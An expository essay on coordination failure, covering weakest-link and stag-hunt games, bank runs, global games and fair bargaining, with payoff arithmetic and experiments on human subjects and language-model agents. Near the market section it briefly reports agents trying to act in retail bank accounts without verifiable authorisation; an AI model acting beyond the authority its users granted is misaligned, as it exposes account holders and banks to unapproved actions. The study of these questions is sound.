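Taking the risk becomes harder to justify as the group grows. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Four teams preparing a software release are in roughly this position if the release can't go out until the slowest one has finished. A common version of the payoff is

payoff = 2 × lowest effort in the group − own effort

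Suppose each agent chooses an effort of either 0 or 10. Each gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 if all choose 10, and 0 if all choose 0. An agent that chooses 10 when anyone else chooses 0 gets −10. With one partner who chooses 10 with probability *p*, an agent that chooses 10 gets an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, so high effort is the better choice when *p* is above 0.5.

With nine partners, high effort succeeds only if all nine choose 10. If each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that all nine do is *p*⁹, and high effort is worth 20*p*⁹ − 10 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.93. If each partner is 90% likely to choose 10, all nine do so only 39% of the time, and an agent that makes the effort loses 2.3 on average.

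Similarity among the partners helps here. If the nine partners are copies that always make the same choice as each other, the probability that all of them choose 10 is *p*, and the agent again needs a confidence of only 0.5.

If agents can choose any whole-number effort level from 0 to 10, there are eleven equilibria, one for each level they could all choose. An agent that goes one higher than the rest loses 1 and gains nothing, and an agent that goes one lower saves 1 but loses 2. Every agent prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one, but no agent can raise the lowest effort alone.

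### What people do when they cannot talk

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students play a weakest-link game for ten rounds without communicating. In each round, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. The researchers announced the lowest number after each round.

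In the first round, 33 of the 107 students chose 7 and only two chose 1. But in all seven groups the lowest number soon fell to 1 and stayed there, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1. They seem to have understood the game. When the researchers removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone chose 7, and when they brought the cost back, the choices collapsed again.

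Fixed pairs did much better with the same payoffs, and twelve of fourteen reached 7. In a pair, a student who keeps choosing a high number for a round or two can show the partner that it is safe to follow. That doesn't work in a group of 15, because the lowest number doesn't rise until every cautious student chooses a higher one.

People playing in pairs can also settle on the safe option when they keep changing partners. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross reported a stag hunt of this kind in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). The safe option earned 800 points. The risky one earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so a player would earn more on average by choosing it only if the other player was more than 80% likely to do the same. Without communication, both students chose the safe option in 97% of the later games. Agents that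 meet once and move on are more like these students than like the fixed pairs.

These early experiments led many economists to think that groups of people usually fail at such games. But Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the later experiments and concluded that failure is probably unusual, in the laboratory and elsewhere, and depends heavily on details such as the payoffs and what players learn between rounds.

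### Language models and the weakest link

Many language models choose high effort in groups where people would not. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models using the payoff formula above. In the standard version, ten agents running on one model chose efforts from 0 to 10 for five rounds. The results were within 20% of the best outcome 64% of the time. In the human experiments, as Kumar and colleagues summarise them, average effort settled at about 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

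Some of the models may have chosen high efforts in the weakest-link game because they tend to pick large numbers, rather than because they trust one another more than people do. Small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B chose efforts between 9.9 and 10. They also took 9.5 to 10 tokens each from a shared pool in another game, where the best joint outcome required everyone to take nothing. In a third game, they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round when about 1.25 would have been enough. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 distinguished better between the games and chose lower efforts in the weakest-link game, between 6.1 and 9.5.

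The instructions may also have helped. They named the game and stated that everyone would do best if all players chose 10, but that this required trust. The students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment had to work out the best outcome from a table of payoffs. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference when they used a differently worded prompt without this statement, but they pooled the results of six games, which could hide an effect in one of them.

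Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play a 20-round stag hunt in which the better outcome required all ten to take the risk. The agents reached that outcome almost regardless of how much they could see of one another's past choices.

### Paying to check a fact for someone else

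In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) put newer models in a stag hunt that looks more like ordinary work. Two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can check for the other agent and post a warning. An agent that checks loses 0.10 and gives up a side task worth 0.35. An agent gets 0.15 if its own final choice is right, and both get another 0.50 if both choices are right.

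Assume that agents pass on and use warnings correctly, and that an agent chooses correctly only if it has received one. An agent that checks while its partner doesn't then pays 0.10 and gets nothing, and the partner gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50:

| | Partner checks | Partner does the side task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent checks** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent does the side task** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

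Compared with the side task, checking gains an agent 0.05 if its partner also checks and loses it 0.45 if the partner doesn't. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore check only if it puts the probability that its partner will check above 0.45/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.90. Both agents do best if both check, but the side task is much safer for each of them.

Malenfant also varied the cost of checking, which changes the confidence an agent needs. The last three columns show how often agents checked:

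| Cost of checking | Confidence needed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 100% | 97% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | never pays | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | never pays | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.40 | never pays | 4% | 13% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly changed as the confidence it needed in its partner rose from 0.70 to 1.00. It also kept checking most of the time at costs of 0.20 and 0.30, although the game has become a prisoner's dilemma at 0.20. Sol stopped almost completely only at 0.40, where two agents that both check do worse than two that don't. This suggests that it was comparing "we both check" with "neither of us does", as a team reasoner would, without accounting for how far it could rely on its partner. An agent maximising the pair's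 average payoff would need a confidence of only 0.30 when checking costs 0.10.

Sol acted very differently when Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour in advance and showed Sol its own payoff from each action. It did the side task in all 1,395 decisions where checking would have lowered its payoff. So when the instructions make its private interest the goal, Sol can follow it exactly, and its willingness to check in the first experiment probably had more to do with what it took the goal to be than with trust.

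Fable 5 looks more like a cautious player. It checked less as the confidence needed rose, and had almost stopped when checking was no longer worthwhile. When Malenfant raised the shared reward from 0.50 to 0.80, which lowers the confidence needed from 0.90 to 0.56, Fable's checking rose from 20% to 68%. When the partner's cooperation was certain, Fable checked 98% of the time even when this lowered its own payoff. We would expect this if doubt about the partner had been holding Fable back. But in the second test, Fable was also told that the partner would make an unsafe choice without a warning, and it often gave this as its reason for checking. Fable's results in the first test are hard to interpret because about half of its output was in an invalid format and none of its pairs succeeded.

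The models differed more clearly in larger groups. When ten agents form a ring, each checking for the next, the shared reward arrives only if all ten check, so each of the other nine must do so with a probability of about 0.988. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of checking fell from 90% in pairs to 74% in groups of three, 38% in groups of five and 15% in groups of ten. Sol's rate never fell below 96%.

Even a 96% checking rate was too low for a selfish agent to gain by checking. If the other nine each check 96% of the time, all nine check only 69% of the time, well below the 90% needed. Sol's groups of ten still averaged about 0.41 per agent, compared with 0.35 if nobody had checked. They did better than selfish agents would have, but any one of them could have gained by not checking while the others did.

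### Whether the agents behave like the students

Opus 4.8 resembles the human subjects most closely, since its pairs usually coordinated and its larger groups did not. But the students in large groups began with fairly high numbers and became cautious after several disappointing rounds, whereas Opus's agents played the game only once and were cautious from the start. Sol and many of the open-weight models did not show the human pattern. Kumar and colleagues varied the number of players from 6 to 20 and found no clear effect of group size, but this result, too, combines all their games.

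In all these results, every agent in a group ran on the same model. This makes the risky choice safer than it would be among different models, because a model that tends to take the risk will have partners that do too. Sinishaw and colleagues' good results in the stag hunt also came from agents that knew they were copies of one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* did pair different models in two stag hunts, but it combines the results with those from four other games into a single coordination rate, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. One of those four games is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so we can learn little from the combined rate about which models take the risk.

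A small experiment, with only 20 trials per condition, suggests that the good results might be fragile when some agents don't cooperate. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) used groups of four agents that could send messages and reached the better outcome only if all four took the risk. When one agent defected at random half the time, the others were slow to give up on the better outcome, and the defector gained an 11% advantage in payoff. More generally, agents that became unsure of one another turned to safer choices, which made the better outcome impossible.

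It is also uncertain how well behaviour in these games predicts behaviour in real work. Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget, then compared the results with how the same models had played the games. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced slightly more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality. The link with completeness was no longer statistically significant when the researchers estimated the two parts of their statistical model separately. An agent's willingness to choose 10 in a game may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will do its share of a job that depends on everyone.

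## Coordination failure in whole markets

Agents can also fail to coordinate without dealing with one another directly. In a market, each agent responds to sales, prices and withdrawals that depend on what many others do. Economists have long used models of this interdependence to explain slumps and bank runs, and the same models may apply when AI agents do the hiring, saving and trading.

### Firms that wait for one another to hire

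Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified strategic complementarity as the common feature of several earlier explanations of unemployment. Strategic complementarity means that each agent has more reason to do something when others do more of it. Cooper and John distinguished this from a positive spillover, which is a benefit from what others do. For example, a homeowner may enjoy a neighbour's garden without having any more reason to plant one.

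Suppose a town has many identical firms. Each worker makes one batch of goods, which costs 2 in wages and sells for 3. The firms' workers are also one another's customers, so what a firm can sell depends on how many people the other firms employ:

| Average number of workers at the other firms | Most batches one firm can sell |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 |
| 80 | 80 |

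When the other firms have between 35 and 65 workers, each extra worker there adds two batches to a firm's sales, perhaps because people who feel sure of their jobs stop saving for bad times. Below that range sales stay at 20 batches, and above it they stay at 80. A firm gains 1 from each batch it sells and loses 2 on each batch it can't sell, so it does best to hire one worker for each batch it can sell.

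There are three equilibria, in which every firm employs 20, 50 or 80 workers and makes a profit of 20, 50 or 80 respectively. If all employ 20, a firm that hires 80 on its own still sells only 20 batches and makes 3 × 20 − 2 × 80 = −100. No firm will therefore expand first, although each would make four times as much if they all expanded to 80. The middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. If average employment slips from 50 to 49, each firm can sell only 48 batches, and as firms adjust, employment falls to 48, 46, 42, 34 and then 20.

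Cooper and John proved that a game where identical agents choose how much to do can have several symmetric equilibria only if there is strategic complementarity. An agent's best response must also, somewhere, rise at least one for one with what the others do. If a firm could sell 30 batches plus half of average employment, the only equilibrium would be an average employment of 60. Complementarity would still magnify shocks. An outside order that let every firm sell 5 more batches would raise employment at each firm by 10, because the new workers would buy things too.

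When there are positive spillovers, everyone prefers the equilibria with more activity. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when an economy gets stuck in a worse one, which is an inferior equilibrium in the sense used here. They also show that even the best equilibrium may fall short of what the agents would choose jointly. This shortfall is not a coordination failure as defined here, because each agent would gain by doing a little less than agreed, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

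### Bank runs

In a bank run, withdrawals encourage more withdrawals. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the standard model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank promises to return deposits on demand but invests most of the money in long-term assets that lose value if sold early.

Suppose ten people each deposit 100 in a bank, which invests the money. The bank earns 10% if it holds the investments for a year, but gets back only 80% of the money if it sells them now. If everyone waits, each depositor gets 110. If everyone withdraws now, the bank raises 800, pays the first eight people in full and closes. So when the others are withdrawing, a depositor who also withdraws has an 80% chance of getting 100, while one who waits gets nothing.

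Depositors have reason to leave well before the bank runs out of money. To pay out 100 the bank has to sell investments worth 125, which leaves less for everyone who stays:

| Number of others who withdraw | Payment for waiting |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 107 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 3 | 98 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 8 | 0 |

A depositor who expects at least three of the other nine to withdraw should therefore withdraw too. Each depositor's fear is reasonable given the others' fear, even if the bank's investments are sound. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, and everyone prefers the first, so the run is a coordination failure. If the government guarantees the 110, waiting is better whatever the others do, and the guarantee costs nothing as long as it prevents the run.

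Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put AI agents in the position of bank depositors. They cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw over $40 billion in one day. In each simulation, fifteen agents had money in a bank for up to twelve rounds. Each agent saw its own position and the bank's overall condition from the previous round, but the agents could not communicate. The bank could have survived if they had kept their money in it, but it failed in 27 of 35 simulations.

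All the depositors in each run used the same model, and most models produced the same outcome in all five runs. The bank always failed with Claude Sonnet, GLM and two versions of GPT, and always survived with DeepSeek. It survived in two of the five runs with MiniMax and one of the five with Qwen.

The design may exaggerate the danger. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing an action, and the simulation then drew the action at random. An agent that reports a 5% chance of withdrawing in each of twelve rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. Fifteen agents that each report a small probability could start a run even if none of them would have chosen to withdraw.

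The same models did much better at crowdfunding, where a project went ahead only if backers pledged enough. Crowdfunding failed in 23% of runs, compared with 77% for the bank. Pledging when too few others did cost backers little, because they got their pledges back and lost only some of the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

### How slightly different information can leave one equilibrium

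So far nothing determines whether depositors run or firms hire. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed an answer in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each agent has slightly different information about the underlying situation. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with two agents deciding whether to invest. The letter θ stands for how good the investment is:

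| | Second agent invests | Second agent stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **First agent stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents know θ, each should invest when θ is above 1 and stay out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes: both invest, or both stay out.

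Now suppose that neither agent knows θ. Each has a private estimate with an independent, normally distributed error, typically about 0.1, and beforehand every value of θ seemed equally likely. They can then reason as follows:

1. An agent whose estimate is below 0 stays out, because it expects to lose money even if the other invests.
2. An agent whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is almost a 50% chance that the other's estimate is below 0. If so, the other will stay out, so investing is worth about 0 − 0.5 on average. Working through the probabilities, an agent should stay out at any estimate below about 0.15.
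3. Each agent knows that the other can work this out. An agent just above 0.15 therefore has the same problem, and the cutoff rises to 0.25, then 0.31, and eventually to 0.5.
4. The argument also works from the top. An agent with an estimate above 1 always invests, so one above 0.85 should invest too, then one above 0.75, and so on down to 0.5.

The only strategy left is to invest if one's estimate is above 0.5. An agent whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other agent's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so its expected payoff from investing is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Investing becomes risk-dominant at this cutoff, which stays at 0.5 as long as the estimates contain some error, however small.

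The result extends to large groups. Suppose investing is worth θ − 1 plus the proportion of other agents who invest. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is again 0.5, and that agents can find it by treating every proportion from none to all as equally likely and then choosing the better action. For banks, the theory predicts that depositors run when bad news passes a threshold, rather than at random.

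The only equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. If θ is 0.4 and both estimates are close to it, both agents stay out and get 0, although each would have got 0.4 if both had invested. Whether this is a coordination failure depends on whether they could have shared their information. If both knew that θ was 0.4, and knew that they both knew it, they could agree to invest and neither would have a reason to back out. While their information stays private, the reasoning above would lead them to back out of any such agreement.

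A more serious objection is that agents in markets also see public information, from which each can infer something about what the others believe. Suppose both agents in the investment game see a public forecast that θ is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.1, the same as that of their private estimates. Each combines the forecast with its own estimate. The game now has one equilibrium in which they invest at almost any combined estimate above 0, and another in which they stay out at almost any combined estimate below 1. The public forecast has made multiple equilibria possible again, and a somewhat less accurate forecast would do the same.

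Market prices are public and reflect traders' private information. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that this can bring back multiple equilibria when private information is precise enough. Morris and Shin use similar reasoning to explain why markets seem to overreact when a central banker says something obvious. The announcement may reveal little about the economy, but every trader learns that the others have heard it. Trading agents that all read the same news feed are in a similar position.

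### A simulated town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether money would move through an economy run by AI agents. Its simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, had 100 agents, 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. In most runs, the agents were based on Qwen3.8-27B. Agents could work shifts, buy food and pay one another, and those who owned businesses could also set prices and pay wages.

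The researchers varied the number of tourists and compared runs lasting two simulated weeks:

| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 |
| Total business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Wages paid to agents (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% |

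Revenue rose 4.6-fold, but the small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance. In another condition, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Nearly two weeks later, they still had about 97% of it. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, compared with 20% to 50% for human households.

In some economic models, prices stay fixed because of a coordination failure, since a firm may gain less by changing its price when other firms keep theirs. But the experiment doesn't show that its market was in an inferior equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no owner could gain by changing prices or wages while the others kept theirs. An owner with several times as many customers could probably have charged more, in which case leaving prices unchanged was a mistake, not an equilibrium. Everyone would also have to prefer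 some other equilibrium, but higher prices would hurt customers and higher wages would cost owners money, at least at first.

Slow adjustment is possible, because agents' relative wealth did change in longer runs. The correlation between their starting and final wealth fell from 0.96 after two weeks to 0.83 after twelve, and to 0.75 in the only 26-week run. However, the long runs had a constant rate of tourist arrivals, so we can't tell from them whether wages would eventually have responded to a boom.

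The most likely explanation is the simulation's design and the agents' inattention to prices. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. With 100 agents and 762 businesses, many businesses probably had no agent that could change anything. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation partly built in the fixed prices. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this.

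Such a test could help settle the question if the researchers reminded only one owner at first. If that owner then earned more by changing prices or wages, the town was not in equilibrium. If owners gained only when all of them changed together, it would look more like Cooper and John's trap. In *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared language-model agents with people in a survey of consumer expectations and found that the agents responded only weakly to trends, which is another reason to suspect the agents themselves. Real businesses that used such agents might have the same trouble, but it would be a failure of competence rather than coordination.

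### The flash crash of 2010

Older automated traders provide some evidence from a real market. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives an explanation by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

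An investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program placed sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

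The rise in volume made the investor's program sell faster. Every 10,000 contracts traded allowed it to sell another 900 in the next minute, although no new buyers had appeared. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, many of the automated systems that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares had stopped because of the sudden price changes. This left so few offers that some shares traded for a penny.

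Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts that the rapid trading back and forth mattered much. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

The crash as a whole was not a coordination failure in the sense used here, because some traders bought shares cheaply and profited. The program that sold without regard to price is better described as badly designed. The withdrawal of the automated systems is a more plausible case. If each stopped because too few others were still trading, there may have been a better equilibrium in which they all continued. A five-second pause was enough to steady the E-mini, which might mean that expectations were the problem, or only that slower buyers needed time to arrive. The official account doesn't establish whether each firm that stopped would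 have preferred them all to continue, which we would need to know to settle the question.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The economic models apply to any agents, human or not, that have preferences and respond to incentives, though the town's agents may not have done this very well. Evidence from real markets is limited because generative AI is not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to remarks by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr in November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

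Faster agents don't change the equilibria, but they give people less time to prevent a move to a bad one. In the example above, employment fell from 49 to 20 in five steps, each of which might take firms months and AI agents minutes. Barr warned that agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically. Human slowness provides some protection against such a run. In the ten-person bank, a run can't start if eight depositors rarely follow the news, because the other two do better by waiting even if one of them expects the other to leave. Agents checking the news for all ten would remove that protection. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make such a run unlikely soon.

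Fast markets can also recover quickly, as share prices did in 2010, but a bank that has sold its investments at a loss cannot undo the sale so easily.

The comparison is probably weaker still because many agents share a few underlying models. Barr warned that traders using a small group of models might respond to news in similar ways, and FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes a similar warning from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. The global-games argument relies on agents making independent errors. Copies of one model that read the same news may make the same errors, so their estimates act more like a public forecast. If the agents know this, there can again be several equilibria. The agents would then probably all choose the same one, good or bad, which is consistent with the all-or-nothing results in the simulated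 bank. Fu and colleagues did not test a bank whose depositors used different models.

Agents could coordinate better than people because they can be copied and inspected. In the ten-person bank, an agent can safely wait if it can verify that seven of the other nine will wait. In principle, the owners of the other agents could let it examine or test copies of them. But a language model may behave differently when given other instructions or information, and a user can change the instructions after the test.

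Making commitments binding may be more practical than predicting what agents will do. Fu and colleagues let depositors form a coalition whose members could withdraw only after giving notice. The simulation enforced this rule, and the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. When the bank instead paid depositors to commit themselves, it failed 46% of the time, partly because the promised payments added to its debts. With one of the GPT models, the bank failed in all five runs even with the coalition.

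Agents' lack of reputations matters less in starting this kind of bank run than in stopping one. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors fear withdrawals by others, whoever they are. A bank may try to stop a run by asking its largest customers to stay, but it must then know whom an agent represents. Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

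## Agents that disagree about which outcome is fair

In a stag hunt, both players agree on which equilibrium is best, but agents that act for different people often disagree about this. On the narrow street, for example, both drivers want one of them to make way, but each wants the other to do it.

Economists often study this problem with a game called the battle of the sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky. In the traditional story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had language models play it with these payoffs:

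| | Second player chooses football | Second player chooses ballet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First player chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. In a third equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59% of the time. The second player then chooses football with probability 7/17, so football is worth 10 × 7/17 ≈ 4.1 to the first player. Ballet is worth the same, 7 × 10/17, so the first player has no reason to change. But the players end up apart 52% of the time, and each gets only 4.1 on average, less than the 7 they would get by always meeting at the other player's favourite.

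Of the three equilibria, only this one treats the players alike. They can do much better, and still be treated alike, by letting a coin toss that both can see decide where they both go. They then always end up together, and each gets 8.5 on average.

### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can alternate instead of tossing a coin. Over ten rounds, each gets 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85, compared with about 41 in the mixed equilibrium. Unlike cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, alternating needs no threat to sustain it, because an agent that refuses to give its partner a turn gets 0 in that round instead of 7.

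Taking turns requires the agents to recognise each other, keep a record and agree on whose turn it is. Akata and colleagues wrote a simple program that alternates, starting with its partner's favourite. If two such programs played each other, one would start with ballet and the other with football. Both would then switch every round, so they would never match.

Language models can make a similar mistake. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes ten-round games of Snowdrift, in which two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather let the other shovel, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. To take turns, they have to shovel in different rounds. Among 600 pairs of agents running on a Qwen model without messages, there were 583 in which both agents alternated between shovelling and resting every round. In 514 of those 583 pairs,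 the two agents shovelled and rested in the same rounds.

### GPT-4 and later models

When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose the option worth more points to it in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five. It earned 50 points and could have earned 85 by following its partner. Rewording the game did not change the result.

GPT-4 did recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was only watching. It began to alternate when they told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Akata and colleagues added an experiment with 195 people. Those who played against GPT-4 with this instruction matched its choices more often and scored higher than those who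 played against ordinary GPT-4.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why predicting first might help. Suppose every agent predicts the others' next moves and makes the best response. If the predictions eventually become correct, the agents will eventually play an equilibrium in every round. Correct predictions are hard to reach, because each agent is predicting others that are also predicting it. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so the agents might take turns or one might always give in.

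Later models have done better, but not uniformly. In the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last rounds, GPT-4o was moderately successful, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These rates measure how often the players' choices matched, not whether they took turns or one always gave in. In the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, the battle of the sexes was one of the three games in which GPT-5.6 Luna did worst with copies of itself.

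### Several fair ways to share a machine

In the battle of the sexes, the players' positions mirror each other, so a coin toss or taking turns is an obvious compromise. Many bargains lack this symmetry. Suppose two agents must divide 100 hours on a shared machine. An hour is worth $3 to the first agent's user, who has work for only 60 hours, and $1 to the second agent's user, who could use all 100. If the agents can't agree, neither user gets any time.

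Economists have proposed several standards for choosing a fair division:

| Standard | Rule | Hours for first user | First user's gain | Second user's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Make the total gain as large as possible | 60 | $180 | $40 |
| Nash | Make the product of the gains as large as possible | 50 | $150 | $50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Give each user the same fraction of the most they could gain | 37.5 | $112.50 | $62.50 |
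| Equal split | Make the gains equal | 25 | $75 | $75 |

If the first user gets *x* hours, that user gains 3*x* dollars and the second gains 100 − *x*. The product of the gains is largest at *x* = 50. The users could gain at most $180 and $100 respectively, and each gets 62.5% of their maximum at *x* = 37.5. The gains are equal at *x* = 25, where 3*x* = 100 − *x*.

All four divisions use the whole machine, and each rule treats the two users impartially. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and measuring the first user's gains in cents would not change either result. The first user's limit of 60 hours changes the Kalai-Smorodinsky result but not the Nash result. If that user had work for all 100 hours, both solutions would give each user 50 hours. A supporter of the Nash solution can argue that losing options nobody would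 have chosen should not change the result. A supporter of Kalai-Smorodinsky can reply that a user who needs less has a smaller claim.

Now suppose each agent has to name the hours it wants, and neither gets any if the demands total more than 100. If the first agent follows the Nash solution and asks for 50, while the second follows the equal-gains standard and asks for 75, both get nothing. If they swap standards, the first asks for 25 and the second for 50, and a quarter of the machine's time goes unused. In both cases, each agent asks for no more than a recognised standard of fairness allows.

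Language models may not often demand too much. When different models played demand games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, their typical demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less. Two agents that each ask for 40% make compatible demands but leave a fifth of the total unclaimed. Agents would probably find it harder to make compatible demands in a case like the shared machine, where an equal split is not the obvious answer.

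### How a fair proposal can look like cheating

In repeated games, agents may make things worse by punishing each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that this can happen even when both are willing to cooperate. They use "normative disagreement" for cases in which separately trained agents follow incompatible standards for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

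1. Different principals train their agents separately and don't agree on a standard of fairness beforehand.
2. The game has several equilibria on the Pareto frontier, and the principals prefer different ones.
3. The players' positions are not symmetrical, so reasonable standards favour different equilibria.
4. Each agent cooperates according to its own standard and punishes a partner that deviates from it.
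5. An agent can't tell a partner that follows another fair standard from one that is being selfish.
6. Two cooperative agents may therefore punish each other.

The third premise excludes games like the ordinary battle of the sexes, where a fair coin toss, if available, satisfies every impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues changed the payoffs to create disagreement. The two players now get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach has the higher total, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A coin toss between these outcomes gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

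The agents trained on a repeated version of this game and on a second game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both players to arrive together. Collecting only these coins gives the highest combined reward but benefits one player more. A standard that also accounts for inequality lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat, in which they cooperated according to a given standard and punished any defection they detected. Others used a learning method called LOLA, which accounts for how the partner is learning. The LOLA agents were not given a standard, but separate training runs still settled on different outcomes.

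In two comparison games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the tit-for-tat agents did not treat a mismatch as defection, but they had no way to resolve it. In the coin game, they punished some moves that followed another impartial standard because they mistook them for defection.

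These were small, specialised agents that knew exactly how much each outcome was worth to their partner, so the experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would affect language models. A language model could ask why its partner took a coin, though it might not believe the answer. In practice, agents may also disagree about what each user stands to gain, even if they share a standard of fairness.

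### Accepting more than one standard

To solve this problem, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. When an agent sees that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as a real defection. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

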